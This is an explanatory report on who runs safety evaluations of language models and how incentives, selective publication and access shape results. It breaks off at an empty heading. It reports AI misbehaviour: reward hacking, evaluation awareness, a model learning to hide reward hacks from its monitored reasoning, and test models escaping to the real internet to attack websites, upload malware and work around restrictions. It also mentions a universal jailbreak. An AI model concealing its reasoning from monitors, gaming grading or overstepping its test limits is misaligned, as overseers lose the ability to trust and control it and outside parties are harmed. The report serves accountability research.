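# Who Evaluates the Safety of Language Models: Developers, Outside Auditors, Red-Teamers and Automated Judges Compared

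## Who tests language models for safety, and what does a test involve?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text and, increasingly, to operate software and carry out long tasks. A safety evaluation tests what such a model does when harm is possible. For example, an evaluator may check whether the model will explain how to make a weapon, whether it gives a sensible answer about the dose of a drug, or whether it cheats when it works unsupervised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and then applying grading logic to the output.

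According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results of safety evaluations help the company decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it and what the next round of safety training should work on. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built.

The developer, the company that trains the model, may test it for safety. If the developer runs and reports the evaluation itself, it is a self-assessment. The results usually appear in a system card, which the developer publishes when it releases a model to describe its tests. Outside auditors are separate from the developer and its customers, and they check a model, a safety claim or a company's practices. They include METR and Apollo Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute does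 similar work. Red-teamers try to make a model behave harmfully to expose its weaknesses. Since a single test can produce thousands of answers, evaluators often use an automated judge, a language model or trained classifier that scores another model's outputs.

### One test in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a new model almost ready for release. An evaluator gives it 300 harmful requests, asking, for example, how to culture a pathogen, break into a hospital's network, or track a former partner's phone.

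Someone first has to choose the risk and write the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to define exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything. In a self-assessment, the developer makes this choice. An outside auditor may write its own list of requests or work from one the developer supplies. Suppose the model answers 6 of the 300 requests, or 2%, when they are worded bluntly. The figure might be several times higher if the test writer disguised the same requests as fiction or homework.

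Another weakness of a list of harmful requests is that a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. The firm combined four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The 300 requests would mostly measure how strictly a model refuses, so a model could do well on them and still tell users falsehoods.

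Next the evaluator needs a model to test, and the developer, which holds the model, decides which version to provide. It might offer a checkpoint (a copy saved during training), the finished model, or the product the public will get, with filters that block some requests before the model answers. Suppose the 6 harmful answers came from the product. The same model without filters might answer 24, and a checkpoint from before safety training might answer most of the 300. Each result would be correct for the version tested. Access also varies in depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send queries and read replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of current third-party evaluations. White-box access extends to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal workings. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the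 developer but is on an outside auditor's staff, has access to internal models, records and employees.

The third step is elicitation, the effort that goes into drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools or extra training. The evaluator decides how hard to try, within the time and budget available. Suppose that instead of asking once, the evaluator asks each question ten times, and that each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in ten is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so roughly 55 of the 300 requests would get a harmful answer at some point. (Real attempts are not independent. Some requests fail every time and others often work, so plain repetition would yield fewer than 55, while a skilled red-teamer who rewrites each failed request could get more.)

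The attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successful, would still be 2%, since 60 of the 3,000 attempts worked. Readers need to know whether a percentage refers to attempts or requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one firm's safety tests, gives the chance of a break within one attempt. On its chemical weapons benchmark, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

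Effort can change results on harder tasks as well. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skill by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute raised the model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

Few evaluators can afford to pay experts to read 3,000 answers, so a judge model then scores them against a rubric, a written list of what counts as a harmful answer. The people who write the rubric and pick the judge have a large influence on the result. If the tested model gave 60 plainly harmful answers and another 45 that opened with a refusal but then supplied half of the method, the attack success rate would be 2% under a rubric that excludes the partial answers and 3.5% under one that includes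 them. Judges also make mistakes, and some show self-preference, a tendency to score their own or similar models' outputs higher than the quality warrants. Anthropic advises evaluators to calibrate judges against human experts' labels, report how well the two agree, and consider scoring with a different model from the one being tested.

Human review of the scores can change a result substantially. METR estimates the longest task an AI agent can complete at a set level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes.

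Finally, someone decides what the score means and what to publish. Six harmful answers out of 300 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 4%. If the previous model gave nine, the improvement from 3% to 2% could easily be due to chance. The evaluator must also consider evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In one Apollo Research test, GPT-5.5 could see that high scores might lead the developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn the skill. It still answered correctly, but Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition.

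The developer decides whether to release the model and what to put in the system card. It could truthfully report that 2% of attempts succeeded, that 18% of requests eventually got a harmful answer, or that the rate had fallen since the last model. An outside auditor may write a separate report, but the contract may give the developer the right to have material removed. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

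### First, second and third parties

Writers on auditing often sort evaluators by their distance from the developer. In a first-party evaluation, a company evaluates its own product. Definitions of the other categories vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, defines second-party evaluators as those the company contracts and third-party evaluators as independent. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a second-party audit as one carried out by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying the system, or by someone the counterparty hires. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends the term to audits by another team within the same organisation.

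If the developer pays a specialist firm to run the 300 requests, the firm is a second party by the definition in *FLARE-AI*, though many people in the industry would call it a third party. *Outsider Oversight* notes that some would also call hired consultants' work a third-party audit, but that it may not count as external oversight because of who pays. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations and on "third-party" assessments by vendors the companies select.

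### Parties and jobs

Of the four terms in common use, "developer" and "auditor" refer to organisations with money, reputations and legal duties at stake, while "red-teamer" and "judge" refer to jobs that either kind of organisation can commission. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, through which the company recruits outsiders to look for new risks and stress-test its systems. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, notes that developers also have their own staff attack their models. Auditing can also be a job inside the company. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "adversarial auditing" among the developer's own methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and deployment.

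A single test can combine these parties and methods. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts did the red-teaming and OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. The experts built their attack software with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got harmful content out of the model across those requests. Similarly, an auditor may use one developer's model to judge another developer's model, or one from the same developer.

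| Role | Typical employer | Typical access | Output | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (its evaluation team) | The company that trains the model | Weights, checkpoints, training records, unreleased models | Internal reports and the system card | Company leaders, then customers, regulators and the public |
| Outside auditor | A non-profit, a firm or a government institute | Often queries only; sometimes reasoning records and documents; more when embedded | A report, which the developer may be able to redact | The developer, and often the public or a regulator |
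| Red-teamer | The developer, an auditor, or nobody (in open contests) | Usually the model with its safeguards on | Working attacks and transcripts | Whoever commissioned the attack, and the staff who repair safeguards |
| Automated judge | None; whoever runs the test selects it | The request, the answer and a rubric | A score for each answer | The evaluator who adds up the scores |

### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

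Evaluators also differ in what they examine. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets a standard. ISO, the international standards body, uses "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products.

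In the invented case, an outsider who sends the 300 requests to the model is testing the model. If the developer has already published its 2%, a reviewer could instead rerun the developer's requests, examine whether the method measures what it should, or ask whether 2% justifies the conclusion that the model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum groups these three activities as "confirmation". To audit the company's practices, the reviewer would have to examine more than the model, such as whether the tested version was the one that customers received, whether staff ran other tests and left them out of the system card, and whether anyone could have delayed the release.

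These tasks call for different skills. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, who works at the research group Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence and finds it odd that so many papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate the two. Under this distinction, METR and the UK AI Security Institute generate facts when they test models for dangerous capabilities, while METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both.

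### Three meanings of "independent"

An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on pleasing the developer. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that embed evaluators with them, that they have no other significant business with those organisations, and that no payment depend on the findings. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's standard for evaluators overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

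An evaluator has independence of method when it develops and selects its own tests. It can have this without financial independence. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that a developer's own employees can do such work if they are separate enough from the team that ran the original tests. An evaluator has independence of publication when it controls what its report contains and when the report appears. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter would let companies redact reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.

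An evaluator may have independent funding, control over the test requests, or freedom to publish without having the other two. A university laboratory may test the new model with a public grant and no money from the developer, but still have to use the developer's 300 requests and get permission before it publishes. A firm that the developer pays may write its own 300 requests and have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

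## How can incentives change a result without anyone lying?

A safety test involves many decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as how many prompts to use or whether a half-refusal counts as a failure. People who care about the outcome tend to find the answer that suits them a little more convincing. If several of these decisions favor the same outcome, the published result can be very misleading even though every number is accurate and everyone acted in good faith.

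### Where an interest can enter

An evaluator cannot test for everything, so someone has to choose which risks to test. Suppose a developer has spent a year training its model to refuse questions about pathogens and has done little about stalking. It will probably have good pathogen tests, and if it reports only those, the system card will show a low failure rate. A group that campaigns against domestic abuse might test the same model with requests to track a former partner and report a high failure rate, and both figures would be correct.

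The result also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. In the earlier example, asking each question ten times raised the share of requests that got a harmful answer from 2% to about 18%. A developer can reasonably argue that ordinary users don't try ten times, though a critic can reasonably reply that attackers do. Evaluators also can't easily tell from a low score whether the model lacks an ability or they failed to draw it out, and those who hoped for a low score have little reason to keep trying.

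The choice of when to stop testing can change a result even if the prompts and scoring stay the same. An evaluator might want to report a failure rate below 8% for a model that actually fails 10% of the time. If the evaluator commits to 200 prompts, the measured rate will be below 8% about 14% of the time. If the evaluator instead checks the rate after 100 prompts, stops if it is below 8% and otherwise runs another 100, the chance rises to about 26%. Stopping early looks harmless because the evaluator already seems to have an answer.

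Managers' choice of threshold can also be influenced by a result they have already seen. After a result of 4.6%, a limit of 5% may seem natural to them, but a result of 5.4% might have persuaded them that 6% was acceptable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires developers to state what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

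Evaluators usually run a test more than once, because early versions contain bugs or badly worded prompts. They then have to decide which run to count, and it is easier to notice faults in a run with an unwelcome result.

The same habit affects how people read ambiguous results. METR had good reason to discount the successes that GPT-5.4 achieved through reward hacking. But an evaluator who checked the transcripts only when a score looked too high would correct inflated scores and miss the ones that were too low.

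Developers generally gain from reassuring results, which make it easier to release a product, but other evaluators may gain from alarming ones. A bounty hunter earns money for each accepted finding, and a campaigning group gets more attention for reporting that a model is dangerous than for reporting that it is safe. An outside auditor may have both incentives, because a developer that pays for the work may prefer good news, while a striking discovery can bring publicity and new funders. Even a developer may welcome a high score on a dangerous skill if customers take it as a sign of a powerful model.

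### Publishing the lowest of five results

The effect of choosing among runs is easy to calculate. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% and each test has 100 prompts. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically falls from the true rate by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

An evaluator writes five versions of the test, all equally defensible and independent of one another, and publishes the lowest result. The results of each version follow roughly a bell curve centred on 10%. For five random draws from a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average value of the lowest draw is the integral of x · 5φ(x)[1 − Φ(x)]⁴ over all x. Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x, so the expression covers the case in which any one of the five draws lands at x and the other four land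 above it. The integral comes to −1.163. The expected published figure is therefore

10 − (1.163 × 3) ≈ 6.5%.

An exact calculation, which accounts for failures coming in whole numbers, gives 6.6%. A single test would show 7% or less about 21% of the time, but the lowest of five would do so about 68% of the time. Any margin of error in the report won't show readers that the result was selected if the evaluator calculated it as though there had been only one run.

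By the same calculation, a critic who ran the same five tests and published the highest result would report about 13.5% on average. The two evaluators' figures for the same model would differ by a factor of two, even though neither misreported a number.

Larger tests reduce this effect. With 1,000 prompts in each version, the lowest of five results would average 8.9%. Overlap between versions reduces it too. If the results had a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of five 100-prompt tests would average about 7.5%. But real versions often also differ in difficulty, so an evaluator who can choose the easiest test may get a figure well below 6.5%.

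A well-documented case of this kind of selection in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models on general quality by having users compare anonymous answers from two of them. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the top score about two standard errors too high. But the versions differed, so some of the advantage may have come from choosing a better one. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every submitted score. Several of them also had an interest in the matter, because they worked at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models and believed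 the leaderboard was showing them to users too rarely.

### Fixing the test in advance

If the evaluator names one of the five versions before running any of them, the expected result goes back to 10%. Chance can still move it by about 3 points, but is as likely to make the model look worse as better. Publishing all five results also works, and their average has a standard error of only 1.3 points. Preregistration means publicly committing to a method and an analysis before collecting the data. Committing to the number of prompts and the threshold also guards against stopping early and moving the limit.

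Preregistration does not stop evaluators from tuning a test on a language model that already exists. They can run the test privately, adjust it until the result looks right and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register their method and then apply it to the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they cannot tune the test on that model in advance.

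Thomas and colleagues tested whether prompts and settings that produce a false result on one model also produce it on the next. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or an AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so a researcher who reported a substantial share of AI-written reviews would be wrong. In the other, models compared the calories in food diaries from consecutive days, where neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced the false result on one model, it did not produce it on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They then preregistered their own experiment. Seven combinations had given a false result on the previous model, and six of them did not give one on the first eligible model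 released afterwards.

A developer could do something similar by registering its safety tests before the final checkpoint exists. But in more than a quarter of the cases on both tasks, the false result carried over to the next model, so registration did not protect against every slanted design. Registration also can't fix a set of prompts that is too easy or make anyone test for a neglected risk. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends the practice but says that AI research venues do not currently require it.

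### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives can change what auditors report comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe working with the state's environmental regulator to test a different way of hiring and paying industrial pollution auditors.

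Under the usual arrangement, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than the cost of proper measurements at most plants. This suggested that auditors often skipped some readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new arrangement, under which:

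- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

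Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the re-checkers to plants under the ordinary arrangement. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the re-checkers found 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

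The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Average pollution at the plants under the new arrangement also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

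Because the experiment made all the changes together, it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find that the pollution auditors reported rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They also argued that the changes reinforce one another. Without re-checks, for instance, auditors might take higher pay without reporting more accurately.

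Auditors probably made up many of the false readings in Gujarat, so the experiment shows how strongly they respond to incentives but is weak evidence about honest judgement. Drug trials are a closer match for cases where evaluators are honest.

### Drug trials and credit ratings

Pharmaceutical companies fund many of the trials that test their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to have favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions also agreed with their results less often, which suggests that the results were interpreted generously.

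The usual measures of poor method did not explain the difference. The industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Checking the quality of an evaluator's work may therefore fail to reveal bias. But the comparison has a weakness, because companies may fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker competitors to test them against.

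Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same combinations of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker sponsored the trial.

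Most of the sponsorship effect seems to have come from deciding which trials to publish. Oostrom estimated that adding the missing trials would reduce the effect by between about half and nine-tenths, depending on how many there were. These estimates are rough, but they fit the best-of-five calculation. Each trial can be sound even when the published set is misleading. Observable differences in trial design, such as dosage and patients' ages, explained very little of the effect. It shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration, although other rules and habits changed in the same period.

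The evidence on credit ratings is more divided. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating. Until 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings, while its competitor Moody's already charged issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P began charging issuers and matched them afterwards. The rise averaged about 20% of a rating category and occurred only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

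A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examined this period and found that once issuers started paying rating agencies, those agencies' predictions of default became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies. One explanation is that a paying client shares more private information. Similarly, an AI auditor with a close relationship to a developer may see more but also feel more pressure.

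A rating agency may rate a client higher because it knows more about the client or because it favours the client, and later defaults can help to show which. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied Indian companies that bought consulting services from the agencies that rated them. These agencies rated their consulting clients 0.3 notches higher on average than other agencies rated the same companies (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). Yet the clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, which is hard to explain if the higher ratings came only from better information.

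Charging investors instead does not remove the conflict. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that investors may want ratings that suit their holdings, so a client who has bet against a company may prefer a low rating. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) explains that investors can also benefit from inflated ratings when regulators tie capital requirements to ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared one investor-paid agency with three issuer-paid ones and found that neither way of paying produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings.

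### How far do these comparisons apply to AI?

The Gujarat experiment depended on a shared method of measurement. An auditor and a re-checker could sample the same chimney with the same technology, typically ten days apart, and compare both readings with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no equivalent method. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to leading models. Organisations make different assumptions about attackers, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges. Many publications also omit basic statistics. In a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

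If a second team reran a developer's 300 prompts on the same checkpoint with the same judge, it would catch an invented figure or a copying error, and it could show whether a published result was unusually lucky. But it couldn't tell whether the prompts were too easy or the evaluator gave up too soon, because it would be repeating those choices. A regulator that wanted to pay AI auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat's second year, would first have to decide whose test to treat as accurate.

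Random assignment and central payment would be easier parts of the scheme to copy because they do not require a meter. However, the experiment tested them only together with re-checks. It also relied on having more than 30 audit firms that could do much the same work, and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Honest AI audits might not change developers' behaviour if a bad result had no consequences for them.

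Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and turn them off later. The re-checkers avoided this by coming unannounced. AI models pose the same problem when they can tell they are being tested (evaluation awareness), but an evaluator may find it hard to disguise a test as ordinary use.

The drug evidence applies better in some ways, since selective publication requires only several results and a choice of which to publish. This may be easier for AI developers than for drug companies. Oostrom puts the average cost of a late-stage clinical trial at $35 million, while a developer can rerun a few hundred prompts quickly and cheaply. Medical journals could also enforce preregistration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but a developer can publish its own system card without a journal's approval.

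The size of the drug effect is harder to apply to AI. Oostrom could compare funders because many had tested the same drugs and measured results on standard scales. A similar estimate for AI would need many evaluators with different funding to run comparable tests on the same version of a model. Without that, the 49% figure is a reason to expect some bias in developers' favour, but readers can't use it to calculate how much to add to a reported failure rate.

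Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay. Harm from AI models is harder to count and to trace to a particular weakness. Developers also change their filters and replace their models often, so nobody may ever find out that a published figure of 6.5% should have been 10%.

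## What can developers' own tests show?

A developer starts testing a model long before anyone outside the company can use it, and it keeps the records, so it can answer questions that outsiders can't. But it also decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish.

### From threshold to release

At a large developer, specialists in fields such as biology and hacking check models for dangerous abilities, while alignment researchers look for deception, cheating and other unintended behaviour. Security staff attack the filters that the finished product will use.

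The leading companies compare the results with thresholds published in advance. Google bases its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks, on Critical Capability Levels. Each level describes an ability that could lead to severe harm if the company added no protections, such as enough hacking skill to make major attacks far cheaper. Nobody can measure that directly before release, so staff test models on stand-ins such as simulated networks. They also set an alert somewhat below each level, which gives them time to prepare protections before a model reaches it.

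During training, staff run quick tests on checkpoints and may respond to a bad result by changing the training data or how they grade the model's work. They run the full set of tests on a nearly finished version. Under the 2025 version of its framework, Google can then release the model generally only after an internal governance body judges the company's safety argument adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At both companies, the decision-makers are employees or board members.

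Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covers tests of dangerous abilities, responses to requests that break the company's usage policy, reward hacking, and safety when the models write code or operate a computer.

### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) first describes the protections Google built into and around the model, including filters, monitoring of accounts after launch, and a programme that gives trusted users wider access. The rest is mostly about severe risks, with 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 7 on hacking and 15 on harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. For each risk, the report describes how harm might occur and then compares the model with the relevant capability level. The weapons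 chapter also covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, either of which could make a low score misleading.

A longer part deals with loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it. Google lists the key assumptions behind its assessment, so critics can dispute them one by one. Google also examined whether AI is speeding up the company's own research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although AI was automating some parts of the work and people remained involved. Only Google could gather this evidence, because it concerns how its own staff spend their time, but Google also decided how large a speed-up would count as significant.

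Little of the report covers outside testing. The three chapters on misuse each have about a page on independent external testing. Google's comparison of the model with its loss-of-control thresholds has no such section, and neither does its assessment of AI research. These are the areas where an outsider would most need internal records.

In Google's public summary, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. They signed the summary, but Google's framework assigns approval of a release to a corporate body and doesn't name an executive who is accountable for it.

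As with any system card, readers can't count the tests that the developer ran and left out.

### The penalty that reached a model's reasoning

The Argon report also gives a clear example of what a developer can learn from its own records. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check this text, usually with automated monitors, because plans to cheat often appear in it.

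In one training run, Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a short passage deep in the report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

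Suppose the model committed 100 reward hacks in an early period, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in actual hacks. It would have hidden about 11 hacks and mentioned 89. By the end, it would have committed 126, hidden about 46 and mentioned 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a small drop, while the number of hidden hacks roughly quadrupled.

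Google compared this with a similar run, done after it had stopped the reasoning from affecting the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence is limited because the run was small and was not part of any production model. Google gave the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

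An outsider could hardly have found this. Someone testing the finished model might have noticed that it took shortcuts without mentioning them, but could not have compared the start of training with the end or known what information the grader had access to. Here, there was no finished product to test. Outsiders therefore depended on Google to disclose the accident, and they can't tell how many similar accidents developers have kept to themselves.

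Even full records help only if someone knows what to look for. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make monitoring less reliable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures this skill did not exist yet.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Developers can also search records on a scale that few outsiders could match. In 2026 Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts from its past evaluations for cases in which a model had reached the open internet when it should not have (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

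The four models Anthropic found had been doing hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but in each case a setup error had connected the test to the real internet. The models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds before release, because the tests were meant to measure raw skill. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download and reuse. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

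The same outside partner had built all four faulty evaluations, so using an outsider did not make the tests safer to run. Anthropic could still find the damage later because it had access to the transcripts.

A developer can also fix the problems it finds, while an outside auditor can only recommend fixes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also added tests to its pre-release checks, including a badly configured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules, to see whether it gives up or breaks them. The company has also been repairing or removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour.

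### What Anthropic's tests missed

These repairs came after the models had attacked real systems. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and that finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. This is strong evidence of the limits of self-assessment, because the company had a strong incentive to catch the problem and more access than anyone else.

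On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

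A complete set of transcripts does little to help the people affected by a model's actions until someone searches it. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably misled no one. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

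Google took longer to disclose a similar incident. Schoon (2026) reports in *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* that the model reached the internet in May 2026. Google confirmed the incident in September, after an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*.

### Short deadlines and thin reports

Developers set their own release dates, and a competitor's launch can make a delay expensive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models, instead of the months they once had. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of that model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, and automated tests have become much better since,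 but they are least likely to help with problems that nobody has thought to write a test for, like the ones Anthropic missed.

Several reports were also missing or thin that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, another name for a system card. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised governments, including at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Google said it had tested the model before release, but outsiders could not check that claim without the card. When the card appeared, an expert on AI governance called it "meager". Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short.

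OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", even as it advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o. Its reason was consistent, since its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but OpenAI's own definition of a frontier model determined whether the public got a report.

Published figures can be wrong, too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 originally gave incorrect results for a test of whether the model cheats when given impossible coding tasks, and nobody outside the company had the raw results to check them against. Anthropic published the correct numbers in August 2025, in an addendum about its next model, and corrected the original card in September, more than three months after its release.

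### Scoring the reports

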